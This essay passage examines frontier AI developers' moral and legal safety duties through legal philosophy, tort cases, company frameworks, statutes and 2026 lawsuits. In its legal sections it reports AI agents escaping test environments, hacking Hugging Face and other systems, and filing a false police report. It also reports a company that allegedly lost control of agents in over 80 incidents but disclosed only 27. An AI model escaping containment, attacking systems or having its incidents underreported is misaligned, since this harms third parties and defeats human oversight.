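In his 1993 essay *The Dependence of Morality on Law*, the Oxford legal philosopher Tony Honoré argued that the morality of a complex society is incomplete without law, because some moral duties have no definite content until law supplies it. For example, people who use roads and hospitals presumably have a duty to help pay for them, but nobody owes a specific amount until a tax law sets it.

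A developer could argue that because no authority has specified its duty to be safe, the duty exists in principle but requires nothing yet, like a tax that nobody has assessed. This excuse works for some duties. For example, no developer can know its share of an overall limit on risk, or on the pace of AI development, until some scheme divides the total among the companies.

The review is different because it makes the developer's own model safer whether or not there is a scheme. It is more like a parent's duty to feed a child. No moral principle fixes the number of meals, and parents disagree about what to serve, but a parent who gives a child no food for a week can't excuse this by saying the duty was incomplete.

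### The clear core and the disputed edge

Suppose five honest regulators, working separately, each name the highest chance of the disaster they would allow. They choose 1 in 5,000, 1 in 10,000, 1 in 20,000, 1 in 100,000 and 1 in a million. The loosest limit is 200 times the strictest, but all five would forbid a release at 1 in 1,000. After the review, which cuts the chance to 1 in 10,000, two would allow the release and three would want more work. The vague duty therefore rules out releasing the model today but leaves open whether the developer may release it in six months.

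How clearly the duty rules out an early release depends on the model's benefits. If the model would cure a common cancer, a sixth regulator might reasonably accept a 1 in 500 risk, and an early release would become open to dispute.

Some requirements hold in almost any case and need no numerical threshold. A developer must not conceal a danger it has found, and it must not release a model that it has itself judged too dangerous. In Aquinas's terms these are conclusions. A company that releases a model against its own findings can't complain that the standard was unclear, because it set that standard itself.

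But a developer can avoid finding danger by never testing its model, and can usually stay within its limits by setting very lenient ones. The core of the duty must therefore include a serious effort to look for danger. The questions that need a decision include which tests count as serious and how much danger may remain afterwards.

Even the rule against concealment is disputed in some cases. Anthropic allows itself to redact its public risk reports to protect trade secrets, privacy and public safety, but it has to disclose that each redaction exists. Until July 2026 it shared the full reports with all staff who had ordinary security clearance, and it now promises to share them with at least 200 employees. Either rule is defensible, and principles of honesty don't determine how many employees should see the full reports.

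### How companies have filled in the details

Help with biological weapons is a good test of how far companies' own answers diverge, because nobody disputes that the danger is grave. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) and Anthropic's scaling policy each set a lower and an upper threshold. According to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026), OpenAI said in August 2026 that it was rewriting its framework because its models were reaching or approaching the critical thresholds.

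| | Anthropic, July 2026 | OpenAI, April 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Lower threshold | The model significantly helps people with basic technical training to make or obtain, and use, weapons that could cause a catastrophe | The model gives people with basic relevant training meaningful help to create known threats |
| Planned response | Keep or improve existing protections, such as filters, access controls and security | Strong security, and strong safeguards against misuse before any outside release |
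| Upper threshold | A well-funded team could use the model in place of one of the world's few hundred top specialists to develop a new weapon | The model lets an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat, or carries out the whole process of making a threat without human help |
| Planned response | Extend the same protections to more uses, and advise policymakers on the worst threats | Halt further development until OpenAI has specified good enough safeguards |

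The lower thresholds nearly match. The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's framework has a single similar threshold, which applies when a model helps people with low to medium resources in ways that add to expected harm on a severe scale, as judged in scenarios the company has worked out. DeepMind then calls for a safety case, a structured argument that the remaining risk is acceptable, before release. The agreement is weak evidence that the companies have found the right standard, because they borrow from one another. OpenAI credits Meta's framework for some of its criteria and notes that its reports parallel Anthropic's.

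The companies' responses differ much more at the upper threshold. If both had the same model and it could help an expert develop a new pathogen, OpenAI's framework would require OpenAI to stop development, while Anthropic could continue with wider protections. Anthropic includes security strong enough to resist well-funded attackers only in its recommendations for the whole industry.

In practice the gap may be smaller, because OpenAI decides when its own halt ends. Its framework has the same rule for hacking ability. In September 2026, OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* that Astra was the first of its models to cross the critical threshold for hacking and would need stronger safeguards. OpenAI wrote the threshold, judged that Astra had crossed it, and decided which safeguards would be enough.

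The companies also set different thresholds for AI that speeds up AI research. Anthropic's threshold is roughly a doubling of the normal pace. OpenAI's critical threshold is either an AI agent that outperforms any human researcher or progress, sustained for several months, that yields a new model generation in a fifth of the time it would have taken in 2024. A company progressing three times as fast as usual might cross Anthropic's threshold but not OpenAI's.

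Neither company's wording specifies how much risk may remain. Anthropic asks for "a strong argument" that people won't become "significantly more likely" to cause a catastrophe. OpenAI wants safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk. In the review case, either phrase could support both the developer's argument for releasing its model at a risk of 1 in 10,000 and its critics' argument against it.

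Legislators have settled one detail, the scale of harm at which a risk counts as systemic. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, written to meet its obligations under California's and the European Union's rules, sets that threshold at about the level California chose, more than 50 deaths or a billion dollars of damage in one incident. The framework OpenAI wrote for itself defines severe harm as thousands of people dead or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. An attack that killed 300 people would therefore meet only the legal definition. No moral theory favours 50 over 40 or 60, but California's legislature picked 50, and OpenAI now has to use that number whether or not it agrees. The law doesn't set an acceptable probability, however, so OpenAI still judges for itself whether a systemic risk is acceptable.

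### The objection to companies setting their own standard

Whoever settles these details decides how much danger other people live with. At Anthropic, the chief executive and a designated safety officer usually make the final decision on whether a risk assessment is adequate. At OpenAI, a group of senior staff recommends safeguards, the company's leaders can reject the advice, and a board committee provides oversight. Aquinas held that making law belongs to the whole people or to someone responsible for the whole community. Nobody has given an AI company that responsibility, so he would not have called either arrangement lawmaking. Kant's objection to one private will binding everyone else supports the same conclusion.

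Companies also interpret their own rules. In July 2026 Anthropic considered a case in which AI greatly speeds up research but other factors slow it down, so overall progress stays steady. It decided that this would not cross its threshold for automated research, because steady progress is less likely to accelerate out of control. The reasoning is respectable, but Anthropic was judging its own conduct, about a month before it published a risk report that applied the threshold.

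In *Corporations Constituting Intelligence*, the law professor Abiri (2026) makes the objection about a different document, the 79-page "constitution" that describes the values Anthropic wants its model Claude to have. Abiri admires the document but argues that being open about a rule is different from having the authority to make it. People who live with Claude's values can read them but can't vote out the people who chose them.

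Abiri's best evidence is an experiment Anthropic helped run in 2023, in which a representative sample of about 1,000 Americans contributed principles for an AI model. Their principles overlapped with Anthropic's own by only about half. A model trained on the public's principles showed less bias on nine social measures and did equally well on language and reasoning tasks. Abiri complains that the 2026 constitution does not mention the experiment.

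"Collective Constitutional AI" shows that asking the public to write an AI model's principles is feasible and changes the result. It provides little evidence about what safety thresholds people would choose, since the public's principles differed from Anthropic's mainly in putting more weight on objectivity and accessibility. The thousand Americans consulted had less to gain from lenient principles than Anthropic's staff, but no more authority over the rest of the world.

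Pope Leo XIV raised the same objection in May 2026 in his first encyclical, *Magnifica Humanitas*. Religion News Service's *In his first encyclical, Pope Leo XIV says AI must serve humanity* (2026) reads one passage as a reference to companies that give their models ethical constitutions. Leo wrote that people must still discuss such frameworks and test them against shared standards of social justice, and that a more moral AI is "not enough if that morality is determined by a few". A company can't answer this objection by showing that its choices are wise, because Leo objects to a few people making them.

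Abiri also worries that a thorough document makes open questions look settled. That worry seems even stronger for safety frameworks, because their tables of thresholds and safeguards look much like regulations. So far, though, they have encouraged legislation. Williams and Freund note that the frameworks served as a foundation for California's and New York's statutes and for the EU's AI Act. Legislators can reject a company's draft, and if they enact it, they answer to voters for it.

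Lawmakers can copy too much of what a developer proposes. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, the blogger thezvi discusses a leaked bill that Anthropic had drafted for Congress, and doubts that it was clearly better than passing nothing, because it would have overridden so much state law.

Even if a developer has no authority to decide what its duty requires, it can't avoid deciding until a legislature acts, since skipping a safety review is also a decision. Its lack of authority is a stronger reason against accepting a risk than against refusing one, because waiting mainly burdens the developer, unless the delay also leads to strangers' deaths.

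Anthropic accepts much of this. It writes that companies may disagree widely about what counts as good risk assessment, and that it would probably be best for third parties to decide which developers must argue for their models' safety and whether the arguments are good enough.

### What could serve until a legislature decides

A public authority can leave some details to developers. *From Principles to Rules* (Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) recommends that governments begin by requiring developers to follow general principles, such as that frontier systems should be safe and secure, and watch closely how they comply. Regulators would add more specific rules as they learn. Specific rules are easier to enforce, but they go out of date and encourage box-ticking. Developers would still make many of the detailed choices, but a regulator could overrule them. This requires regulators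 with enough expertise, which the paper says governments should urgently build up.

Ball (2025), in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, proposes that governments authorise competing private bodies to certify developers. A developer that opted in would get protection from lawsuits over its customers' misuse of its models. Because the bodies' authority would come from a statute, the proposal answers part of the legitimacy objection. But careless developers could stay out, and some victims of misuse would lose the chance to sue the developer because of a certificate they had no say in. The proposal also can't help until legislators pass that statute.

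Outside review is available now. Anthropic promises an outside review whenever a heavily redacted risk report covers a model that has crossed its automated research threshold. Reviewers must have no financial interest in the company, and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must approve them. Anthropic asks them to publish their comments within 30 days, and they may criticise the company as long as they keep its confidential information secret. But they normally receive the report only after the chief executive has approved it, and they can't stop a release. They can make a disagreement public, as METR did in its August review.

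Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues (2026), in *Who Can Say No?*, argue that this isn't control, because control includes being able to stop a decision before it is too late to matter. As far as they can see, no laboratory has described who outside the company could stop anything. They propose an independent team inside each one, with the same access as employees and paid from a pooled fund, so that no company pays its own supervisors. The person in charge would not report to the chief executive, and could stop a short, published list of actions:

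- starting a training run above a set size
- releasing a model above a set level of ability
- letting AI agents operate outside a closed test environment

They want each company to start with the easier task of publishing the names of the people who can halt a project, how long each model took to build and to check, and which checks it must finish before its next major step. The list of required checks may be the most useful, because a company that has to name its conditions in advance can't lower them once it has seen the results. The developer in the review case would choose its limit before knowing that keeping to it would cost $3 billion.

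The veto is harder to arrange. Rosenbacke and colleagues would create it by contract, citing New York's banks, which supervised one another through a clearing house before the United States had a central bank. But they admit that a company ordered to stop with years of work at stake could withdraw from the contract or move the work abroad. To protect the first company to sign, the contract's stops on training and release would take effect only once enough others had signed. A supervisor may also fail to use its powers. Switzerland's financial regulator had worried about Credit Suisse for years but never used its strongest power before the bank collapsed in 2023. Three of the four authors disclose that they work on tools for reviewing decisions of this kind, so they have an interest in the idea, though the Swiss example counts against their proposal.

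A supervisor with a veto would also need a standard for using it. If the risk were 1 in 1,000, the supervisor in the review case could stop the release with little hesitation. If it were 1 in 10,000, the supervisor would have to decide how much risk 8 billion people should bear, with no more mandate from them than the developer has. Independence makes that decision less self-serving, which is a large improvement, but it doesn't give anyone the authority to decide.

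Until somebody has that authority, a developer has to choose a limit within the range that reasonable people dispute, publish it with its reasons, and be ready to give it up. If it has been using a limit of 1 in 10,000 and a legislature later sets one of 1 in 20,000, it has to adopt the stricter one even if it still thinks its own was better, just as a driver who prefers the left has to move over once the law picks the right. If the legislature sets 1 in 5,000, the developer may keep its stricter limit, since being more cautious than the law requires doesn't endanger anyone the way driving on the wrong side of the road does.

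## How these duties compare with legal duties

Courts, as well as legislatures, create legal duties. In common-law countries such as Britain and the United States, judges have built up much of the law on careless injury case by case, and it applies to AI companies without mentioning them. According to *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance* (van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung, 2024), tort law, the law of civil wrongs, requires everyone to take reasonable care not to injure other people or damage their property. A company owes this duty to everyone its activities foreseeably put at risk, whether or not they are its customers. The developer in the review case therefore already has a legal duty of care, although no statute requires it to get an outside review.

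### The snail and the tugboats

In August 1928 May Donoghue drank ginger beer that a friend had bought her in Paisley. She said that the remains of a snail floated out of the bottle and that she fell ill. Because her friend had paid, she had no contract with anyone, and the manufacturer, David Stevenson, argued that he owed her nothing. In 1932 the House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, held by three votes to two that a manufacturer owes consumers a duty of care. The parties settled after the ruling, so nobody ever proved that there was a snail.

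In *Donoghue v Stevenson*, a case about a bottle of ginger beer, Lord Atkin set out a general duty to take reasonable care to avoid acts that one can foresee would be likely to injure one's neighbours. He defined a neighbour as anyone so closely and directly affected by an act that the person acting ought to have them in mind. Atkin thought the law of negligence rested on "a general public sentiment of moral wrongdoing", but he added that the law can't give a remedy for everything a moral code would condemn.

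Like Donoghue, the people at risk in the review case bought nothing from the company. A developer might object that 8 billion people can't all be its neighbours, and judges do sometimes limit liability that would otherwise be enormous or impossible to determine. But the developer's own tests found the danger, so it could hardly call the harm unforeseeable.

A developer could point out that its four rivals don't do reviews either. A similar defence failed in a 1932 American case. Two tugs, one of them the *T.J. Hooper*, were towing coal barges along the Atlantic coast when a gale sank two of the barges. The tugs had no working radio receivers, so their crews missed the forecasts that would have sent them into harbour. Hardly any tug owners supplied receivers at the time, but Judge Learned Hand still held the owners liable, because a whole industry "may have unduly lagged" in adopting a cheap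 new device. Courts often give custom a lot of weight as evidence of what reasonable care requires, but they can still find that a customary practice falls short.

In 1947, in a case about a barge that broke loose in New York harbour with nobody aboard, Hand expressed the test for negligence as a formula. An owner who skips a precaution is negligent if its burden, B, is less than P × L, where P is the probability of an accident and L is the loss if it happens. If the precaution would only reduce that probability, P is the size of the reduction. For the review, P × L is therefore $72 billion, the same benefit that the ideal regulator would count, and B is the developer's $3 billion. Skipping the review is clearly negligent by Hand's formula.

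A jury would see these figures only after the disaster, when it is hard to believe that the chance was only 1 in 1,000. In a 1995 experiment by Kim Kamin and Jeffrey Rachlinski, about three-quarters of the people asked beforehand whether a city should guard against a flood thought the flood too unlikely to justify the expense. Most of those told that the flood had happened thought the city negligent for not guarding against it. Such hindsight would hurt a developer even if the risk it took had been reasonable.

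### Paying without being at fault

Some activities are so dangerous that the people who do them must pay for any harm they cause, even if they took every reasonable care. Lawyers call this strict liability, and the usual examples are keeping wild animals and storing explosives in a populated area. Van der Merwe and colleagues explain that courts decide whether an activity qualifies by considering how large the risks are, whether care can reduce them, how useful the activity is and whether it is common in the community.

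Training frontier models is rare and could do unusually great harm, which favors strict liability. But in the review case, care would remove nine-tenths of the danger, and that counts against strict liability, as does the model's usefulness. Courts are also reluctant to add to the list of abnormally dangerous activities, and they usually don't apply strict liability for such activities to makers of dangerous objects that have already left their possession.

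Strict liability would make the most difference to a developer that did the review. If the remaining 1 in 10,000 risk led to harm, the company would probably not be liable under negligence law, because it had taken reasonable care, but it would still have to pay under strict liability. Such a rule rests on the moral idea that whoever profits from a danger should pay for the harm it causes, and it doesn't imply that creating the danger was wrong.

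### What a court does when it makes a company pay

Legal theorists disagree about the purpose of tort law. On one view, courts enforce duties that people already owe one another. In *The Idea of Private Law* (1995), Ernest Weinrib drew on Aristotle and Kant to argue that a tort is a wrong by one particular person to another, and that damages correct that wrong. In *Private Wrongs* (2016), Arthur Ripstein developed a similar theory from Kant's idea that nobody is in charge of anyone else. He argues that a person's right survives its violation, so damages give the victim the nearest possible substitute for what they still have a right to.

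John Goldberg and Benjamin Zipursky also think that torts are genuine wrongs. In *Recognizing Wrongs* (2020), they argue that tort law gives victims the power to respond to a wrong through the courts. They are more cautious about tort law's link with morality, because judges draw on ordinary ideas of how people should treat each other but give the resulting legal duties their own content.

On the other view, tort law is a tool for reducing accidents. Guido Calabresi wrote in *The Costs of Accidents* (1970) that the main aim of tort law, apart from justice, should be to minimise the cost of accidents plus the cost of avoiding them. Two years later, Richard Posner interpreted Hand's formula the same way. If companies have to pay for harm they could have prevented cheaply, they will spend money on safety until another dollar prevents less than a dollar of harm.

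The tool view has some difficulty explaining why courts award damages to the victim, since a fine paid to the state would deter a company just as well. Its defenders answer that victims need a reason to sue, which is true but seems roundabout. The wrongs view has a simpler explanation, which is that the victim gets the money because the company wronged them. But it has more trouble explaining why luck affects who has to pay. If two drivers look at their phones for the same five seconds and one hits a cyclist, only that driver has to pay.

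If Weinrib and Ripstein are right, a court that finds the developer negligent recognises a duty the developer already had on the day of release. The decision is evidence of that duty, which is grounded in the victims' right not to suffer careless injury. On the tool view, the legal duty exists because imposing it has good results, so we can infer little from it about what the company would owe people if there were no courts. A company could even regard damages as a price. Oliver Wendell Holmes, later a Supreme Court justice, wrote in 1897 that a legal duty to keep a contract is merely a prediction that you will pay damages if you break it.

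The two views diverge most over disasters too large for any court to remedy. The threat of damages can't deter a company from causing harm far beyond what it could pay, so on the tool view tort duties are of little use there and governments need another tool. On the wrongs view the duty is as strong as ever and only the remedy has failed, as when a hit-and-run driver gets away. The wrongs view seems better here, but even it doesn't cover the whole moral problem, because negligence is a tort only if it injures somebody. If the developer skips the review and no disaster follows, it has committed no tort, though it has still risked other people's lives.

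### Why lawsuits leave so much uncovered

Most suits over AI therefore come from people who have already been harmed. Families and survivors of a 2025 shooting at Florida State University are suing OpenAI over its chatbot's alleged part in the attack. Mathur-Ashton (2026) reports in *OpenAI Says Amended FSU Shooting Claims Still Fail* that the company asked a federal court in November to dismiss several of the claims.

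Plaintiffs must also prove that the carelessness caused their injury. Someone who loses money after a hacker steals their bank password may never learn that AI was involved, let alone whose. Even plaintiffs with perfect information could fail, because they must usually show that the carelessness more likely than not caused the harm. The six-month review would prevent nine disasters in ten, so its absence probably caused any disaster that followed. Suppose a cheaper precaution would cut the danger by only 40%. It would prevent 3,200 expected deaths, worth $32 billion, and Hand's formula would require it if it cost less than that. But six disasters in ten would have happened anyway, so on these statistics alone no victim could show that skipping the precaution had probably caused the harm.

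Courts have sometimes relaxed the rule that plaintiffs must show which defendant harmed them. In 1980 California's supreme court heard a case brought by women who had developed tumours because their mothers took a drug during pregnancy. Many companies had sold the same drug, so the women couldn't identify the manufacturer, and the court let them recover damages from each company according to its share of the market. A court could perhaps do the same if nobody could tell which of five similar models had caused a disaster.

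No such adjustment would help after a disaster that bankrupted the developer. *AI Labs Say Their Tech Could Kill Everyone* (Athrappully, 2026) reports that Anthropic warned in a November 2026 filing that a catastrophe might be too large for the entire insurance industry to underwrite. If a disaster killed nearly everyone, no courts would be left to hear claims against the developer.

Van der Merwe and colleagues add that a company afraid of negligence suits may avoid investigating or recording a danger, since its records could become evidence against it. For these reasons they regard tort law as a supplement to regulation, though a useful one until regulators act. They also note that courts usually treat obeying regulations as necessary but not sufficient for reasonable care. A company can therefore comply with every statute and still breach its duty under tort law.

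### Suing before the harm

An injunction, a court order to stop doing something, could in principle prevent a disaster. In 2025 Tamlyn Hunt, a lawyer in Hawaii, asked for one to keep OpenAI's products out of the state until the company had adequate safety measures. The U.S. District Court for the District of Hawaii dismissed the case, *Hunt v. OpenAI, Inc* (2025), for two reasons. A plaintiff in federal court must face a concrete injury that is "certainly impending", and Hunt's predictions about jobs, culture and misinformation were too speculative. Hunt also faced no greater risk than other residents. The second reason is morally odd, because a danger isn't more acceptable when it threatens everyone equally.

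The judge added that stopping OpenAI wouldn't remove the danger while similar companies carried on. This "someone else will" argument is more defensible in this legal context because the question was whether a court could help Hunt, which is different from whether OpenAI was acting wrongly.

Some American courts let people sue over quite small risks. In 2006 a federal appeals court let an environmental group with nearly half a million members sue over a 1 in 200,000 lifetime risk of skin cancer, since two to four of its members would probably get the disease. In the review case, the same group would have a 1 in 1,000 chance of losing about 500 members and would otherwise lose nobody. It isn't clear that a court would call that an impending injury.

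### The statutes and orders of December 2026

Statutes can apply before anyone is hurt, but most AI statutes in force in the United States require disclosure and don't limit risk. California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, requires large frontier developers to publish a safety framework, report on new models and tell the state about serious incidents. It also bars them from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. The act sets no limit on how dangerous a model may be, but it requires developers to follow their own frameworks, so a developer whose framework promises an outside review has a legal duty to get one. However, the maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, and skipping the review would save the hypothetical developer $3 billion.

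New York came closer to limiting risk. The RAISE Act, as its legislature passed it in June 2025, would have banned the release of any model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. That is roughly the negligence standard, except that no one would have to be harmed first. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December 2025 after agreeing on changes that dropped the ban and brought the law close to California's. From January 2027 it will require large developers to publish their safety practices and report incidents within 72 hours. Connecticut has also protected whistleblowers at frontier developers, according to the law firm Faegre Drinker (2026).

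Even the disclosure laws may not last. Transformer's *The lawsuit that could kill all AI transparency laws* reports that SpaceXAI, Elon Musk's AI company, is challenging a California law on training data as a violation of the First Amendment's free speech protections. Legal experts worry that an appeals court could rule broadly enough to invalidate other transparency laws too.

The European Union's AI Act limits risk in general terms, by requiring providers of the most powerful general-purpose models to assess and reduce systemic risks, not just describe them. Since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has had the power to evaluate these models, restrict their sale and fine providers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A company with $50 billion in revenue could owe $1.5 billion, half the cost of the review, and losing the European market could cost it much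 more.

The act exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market. Bloomberg reported on 4 December that the Commission planned to investigate Anthropic and OpenAI formally, after both disclosed that agents had got out of test environments and hacked other systems. Some lawyers argue that the exemption covers those tests, but under the Commission's guidelines a provider's duties run through a model's whole life, starting with its main training run. If the lawyers are right, the act governs a model's release but not the experiments that may be most dangerous.

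Under the June 2026 executive order, the United States government has a "voluntary framework" that gives it early access to models and disclaims any licensing requirement. In practice the government has gone further. On 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, and it let them return on 1 July. OpenAI limited its first release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. An October article in Lawfare called the result a de facto licensing system. As of early November the administration was refusing to release information about the framework, so a developer can't look up how much risk is too much. The framework doesn't limit risk on paper, and although officials can stop a release, there is no published standard for when they should.

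### The suit to freeze development

On 12 November 2026, Irreplaceable Education Fund, Public Citizen, Heat Initiative and the Alliance for Secure AI sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI division in San Francisco. Their *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) opens with the July attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents, then lists other incidents, including a false report to the Philadelphia police. The four nonprofits want a court to bar the companies from developing or deploying any system more capable than their best current one.

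They rely on California's Unfair Competition Law, an unusually flexible statute that prohibits unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. Courts read "unlawful" to include violations of other laws, so breaking almost any law can also be unfair competition. For example, the Institute for Law & AI notes that California's law on training data has no enforcement clause of its own, and expects the state to enforce it through the Unfair Competition Law.

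The word "unfair" covers more conduct. Courts have used several tests of unfairness, and under some, the question is whether a practice offends a public policy the legislature has declared. According to Athrappully, the nonprofits cite California's policies of promoting the safe development of frontier AI, preventing public nuisances and protecting computers from unauthorised access. On this theory, the mention of "due care" in SB 53's preamble could help show that carelessness is unfair.

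In a press release reproduced in Orlando Advocate's *Coalition of Nonprofits Files Landmark Lawsuit to Stop Development of Advanced AI*, Robert Weissman of Public Citizen says that the suit asks the court to "apply existing law". That is plausible for the hacking, which other statutes already prohibit, but much less so for a freeze on all stronger models, because the legislature considered frontier AI in 2025 and chose to require disclosure. Common Dreams' *Landmark Lawsuit Aims to Stop Big Tech’s Advanced, Unregulated, and ‘Insane’ AI* quotes the groups' lawyer, Matthew Platkin, calling it illegal to release products that companies know are "unsafe in any respect". That standard would also prohibit cars and kitchen knives, since their makers know they can injure people.

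The nonprofits first have to show that they may sue. State courts don't apply the federal rules that defeated Hunt, but since 2004 private plaintiffs under the Unfair Competition Law have had to show that they lost money or property. In an earlier case, OpenAI cited a state supreme court ruling that this test is "substantially narrower than federal standing", according to the brief in HackerNoon's *The OpenAI Case*. Boston 25 News reports that the nonprofits claim they had to divert resources from other work to deal with the threat. This argument has some support, because in 2023 the same court let a doctors' association sue the insurer Aetna after the association had spent staff time responding to a practice that threatened its mission.

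### The states' suits

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI four days after the nonprofits did, and he doesn't have to show any financial loss. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* brings claims under the Unfair Competition Law and for public nuisance, which covers interference with rights that a whole community shares. It calls the July attack "entirely foreseeable" because, it alleges, OpenAI knew its models were dangerous and tested them in a flawed environment without proper oversight. Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) reports the allegation that OpenAI told investigators about more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents, but told the public about only 27.

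The state wants an order to stop the alleged practices, the surrender of any resulting profits, and $2,500 from each defendant for each violation. If a court counted 80 incidents as 80 violations, the two defendants would owe $400,000 between them. The court could instead count each person OpenAI misled, which would make the total far larger. An order to change how OpenAI tests its models probably matters more than either sum.

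According to CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*, OpenAI replied that the suit singles it out over "a challenge that's been identified by every major AI lab". This may be relevant to what care was possible if OpenAI means that nobody has solved the problem. But if it means that everyone else does the same, tug owners made that argument in *The T.J. Hooper* in 1932 and lost.

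Florida sued OpenAI and Sam Altman in June, claiming negligence, defective products and deception, according to Washington Examiner's *Florida attorney general sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over deceptive practices*. In September it asked for a temporary order against developing new models without independent guardrails, as Stan (2026) reports in *Stop calling it safe*. That request was still pending in mid-November, according to Hindustan Times' *Nonprofit groups sue OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and SpaceX's AI division*.

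Eight more states sued OpenAI in their own courts on 14 October, mainly over harm to young users. According to Geo News' *OpenAI faces yet another legal challenge* (2026), the states also want to stop OpenAI from developing models that can improve themselves unless it can ensure the models are aligned with human values. A judge would struggle to decide whether a company had met that condition. As of early December, no court had decided whether the law requires any of these limits on development.

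### When a voluntary commitment has legal effect

Companies' promises to the public rarely count as contracts, because the public gives nothing in return. American courts sometimes enforce a promise without an exchange if someone reasonably relied on it and would otherwise suffer an injustice. A researcher who turned down another job because of Anthropic's pause commitment might sue on this basis, but would have to show that it was reasonable to rely on a policy that allowed for revision.

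A safety commitment is more likely to matter in court as a statement of fact. California's complaint alleges that OpenAI assured the public that it monitored its models closely and tested them in secure environments, while failing to follow its own internal policies. The alleged wrong is deception, so the case would be weaker against a company that had never made such assurances. Commitments can also affect negligence claims. Once most of an industry follows a safety standard, courts treat a company's failure to follow it as strong evidence of carelessness, even if no law requires the standard.

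Companies therefore have a legal reason to promise as little as possible, which worsens the moral problem of promises. SB 53 partly corrects this by requiring every large developer to publish a framework and follow it, but each company still decides how strict its framework is.

### Moral and legal duty side by side

| | Moral duty | Negligence | SB 53 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source | The danger to other people, a promise or another ground | Court decisions | The California legislature |
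| Content | Don't seriously endanger people without good reason | Take reasonable care | Publish a safety framework, follow it and report serious incidents |
| Who may complain | Anyone the developer endangers, even if nothing happens | People who suffer injury | The state attorney general |
| Proof | No formal standard, and the duty holds even if nobody can prove a breach | Carelessness and causation, each more likely than not | A breach of the act or of the company's own framework |
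| Remedy | Stop, warn people, repair the harm | Usually money, sometimes an injunction | Up to $1 million per violation |
| Excuses | Ignorance the developer couldn't have avoided, or good evidence that waiting is more dangerous | The harm was unforeseeable, or the precaution cost too much | The company complied, however dangerous the model |

The row on proof shows why outsiders should be slower to accuse a company than the company should be to accuse itself. The hypothetical developer knows that its tests found a 1 in 1,000 danger. Other people may not, and a public accusation without evidence could be unfair to an innocent company. A court's strict procedures protect defendants from that mistake, but they don't give a developer that knows the facts any reason to ignore them.

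### Blame for the past, punishment only for the future

Suppose the developer releases its model without a review, and a year later Congress requires outside reviews. The United States Constitution forbids laws that make past conduct a crime, so Congress couldn't send the executives to prison for the earlier release. The ban exists because people need to be able to find out in advance what the state will punish, and because a government could otherwise punish its enemies by criminalizing things they had already done.

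Critics may still blame the executives for gambling with other people's lives, because blame doesn't need a statute and the gamble was wrong at the time for reasons the executives could have understood. It would be unfair to blame them for not following a detail that only the new law settled, such as the exact length of a review. The ban on retroactive punishment also doesn't prevent prosecution for acts that were already crimes. If the model had killed 8 million people, prosecutors could consider manslaughter charges, since manslaughter covers some reckless killing.

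In 1958, H.L.A. Hart discussed the case of a German woman who wanted to be rid of her husband and reported his insulting remarks about Hitler in 1944. A court sentenced him to death, though he survived. After the war, as Hart understood the case, a West German court convicted her by declaring the Nazi statute too immoral to be law. Hart thought it would have been more honest to pass a retroactive law and admit that punishing her meant sacrificing an important principle. Similarly, a government that wanted to punish AI executives after a disaster shouldn't pretend that its new safety rules had been in force all along.

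Judges routinely do something like this in civil cases. Stevenson sold his ginger beer four years before the House of Lords announced the duty he was accused of breaching, and the tug owners went without radios before any court had said they needed them. Dworkin objected to this in cases where a judge creates a new duty just to get better results in future, because the losing side pays for breaking a rule that didn't exist when it acted. The objection is much weaker if the court is recognising a duty the defendant already had. This gives judges a reason to treat negligence as a wrong, and not merely as a tool for getting better results, at least when they extend it to something new like a frontier model.

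A new statute can also apply to an existing model without punishing anyone for past conduct. If the developer is still selling the model when Congress acts, the law can require a review as a condition of further sales.
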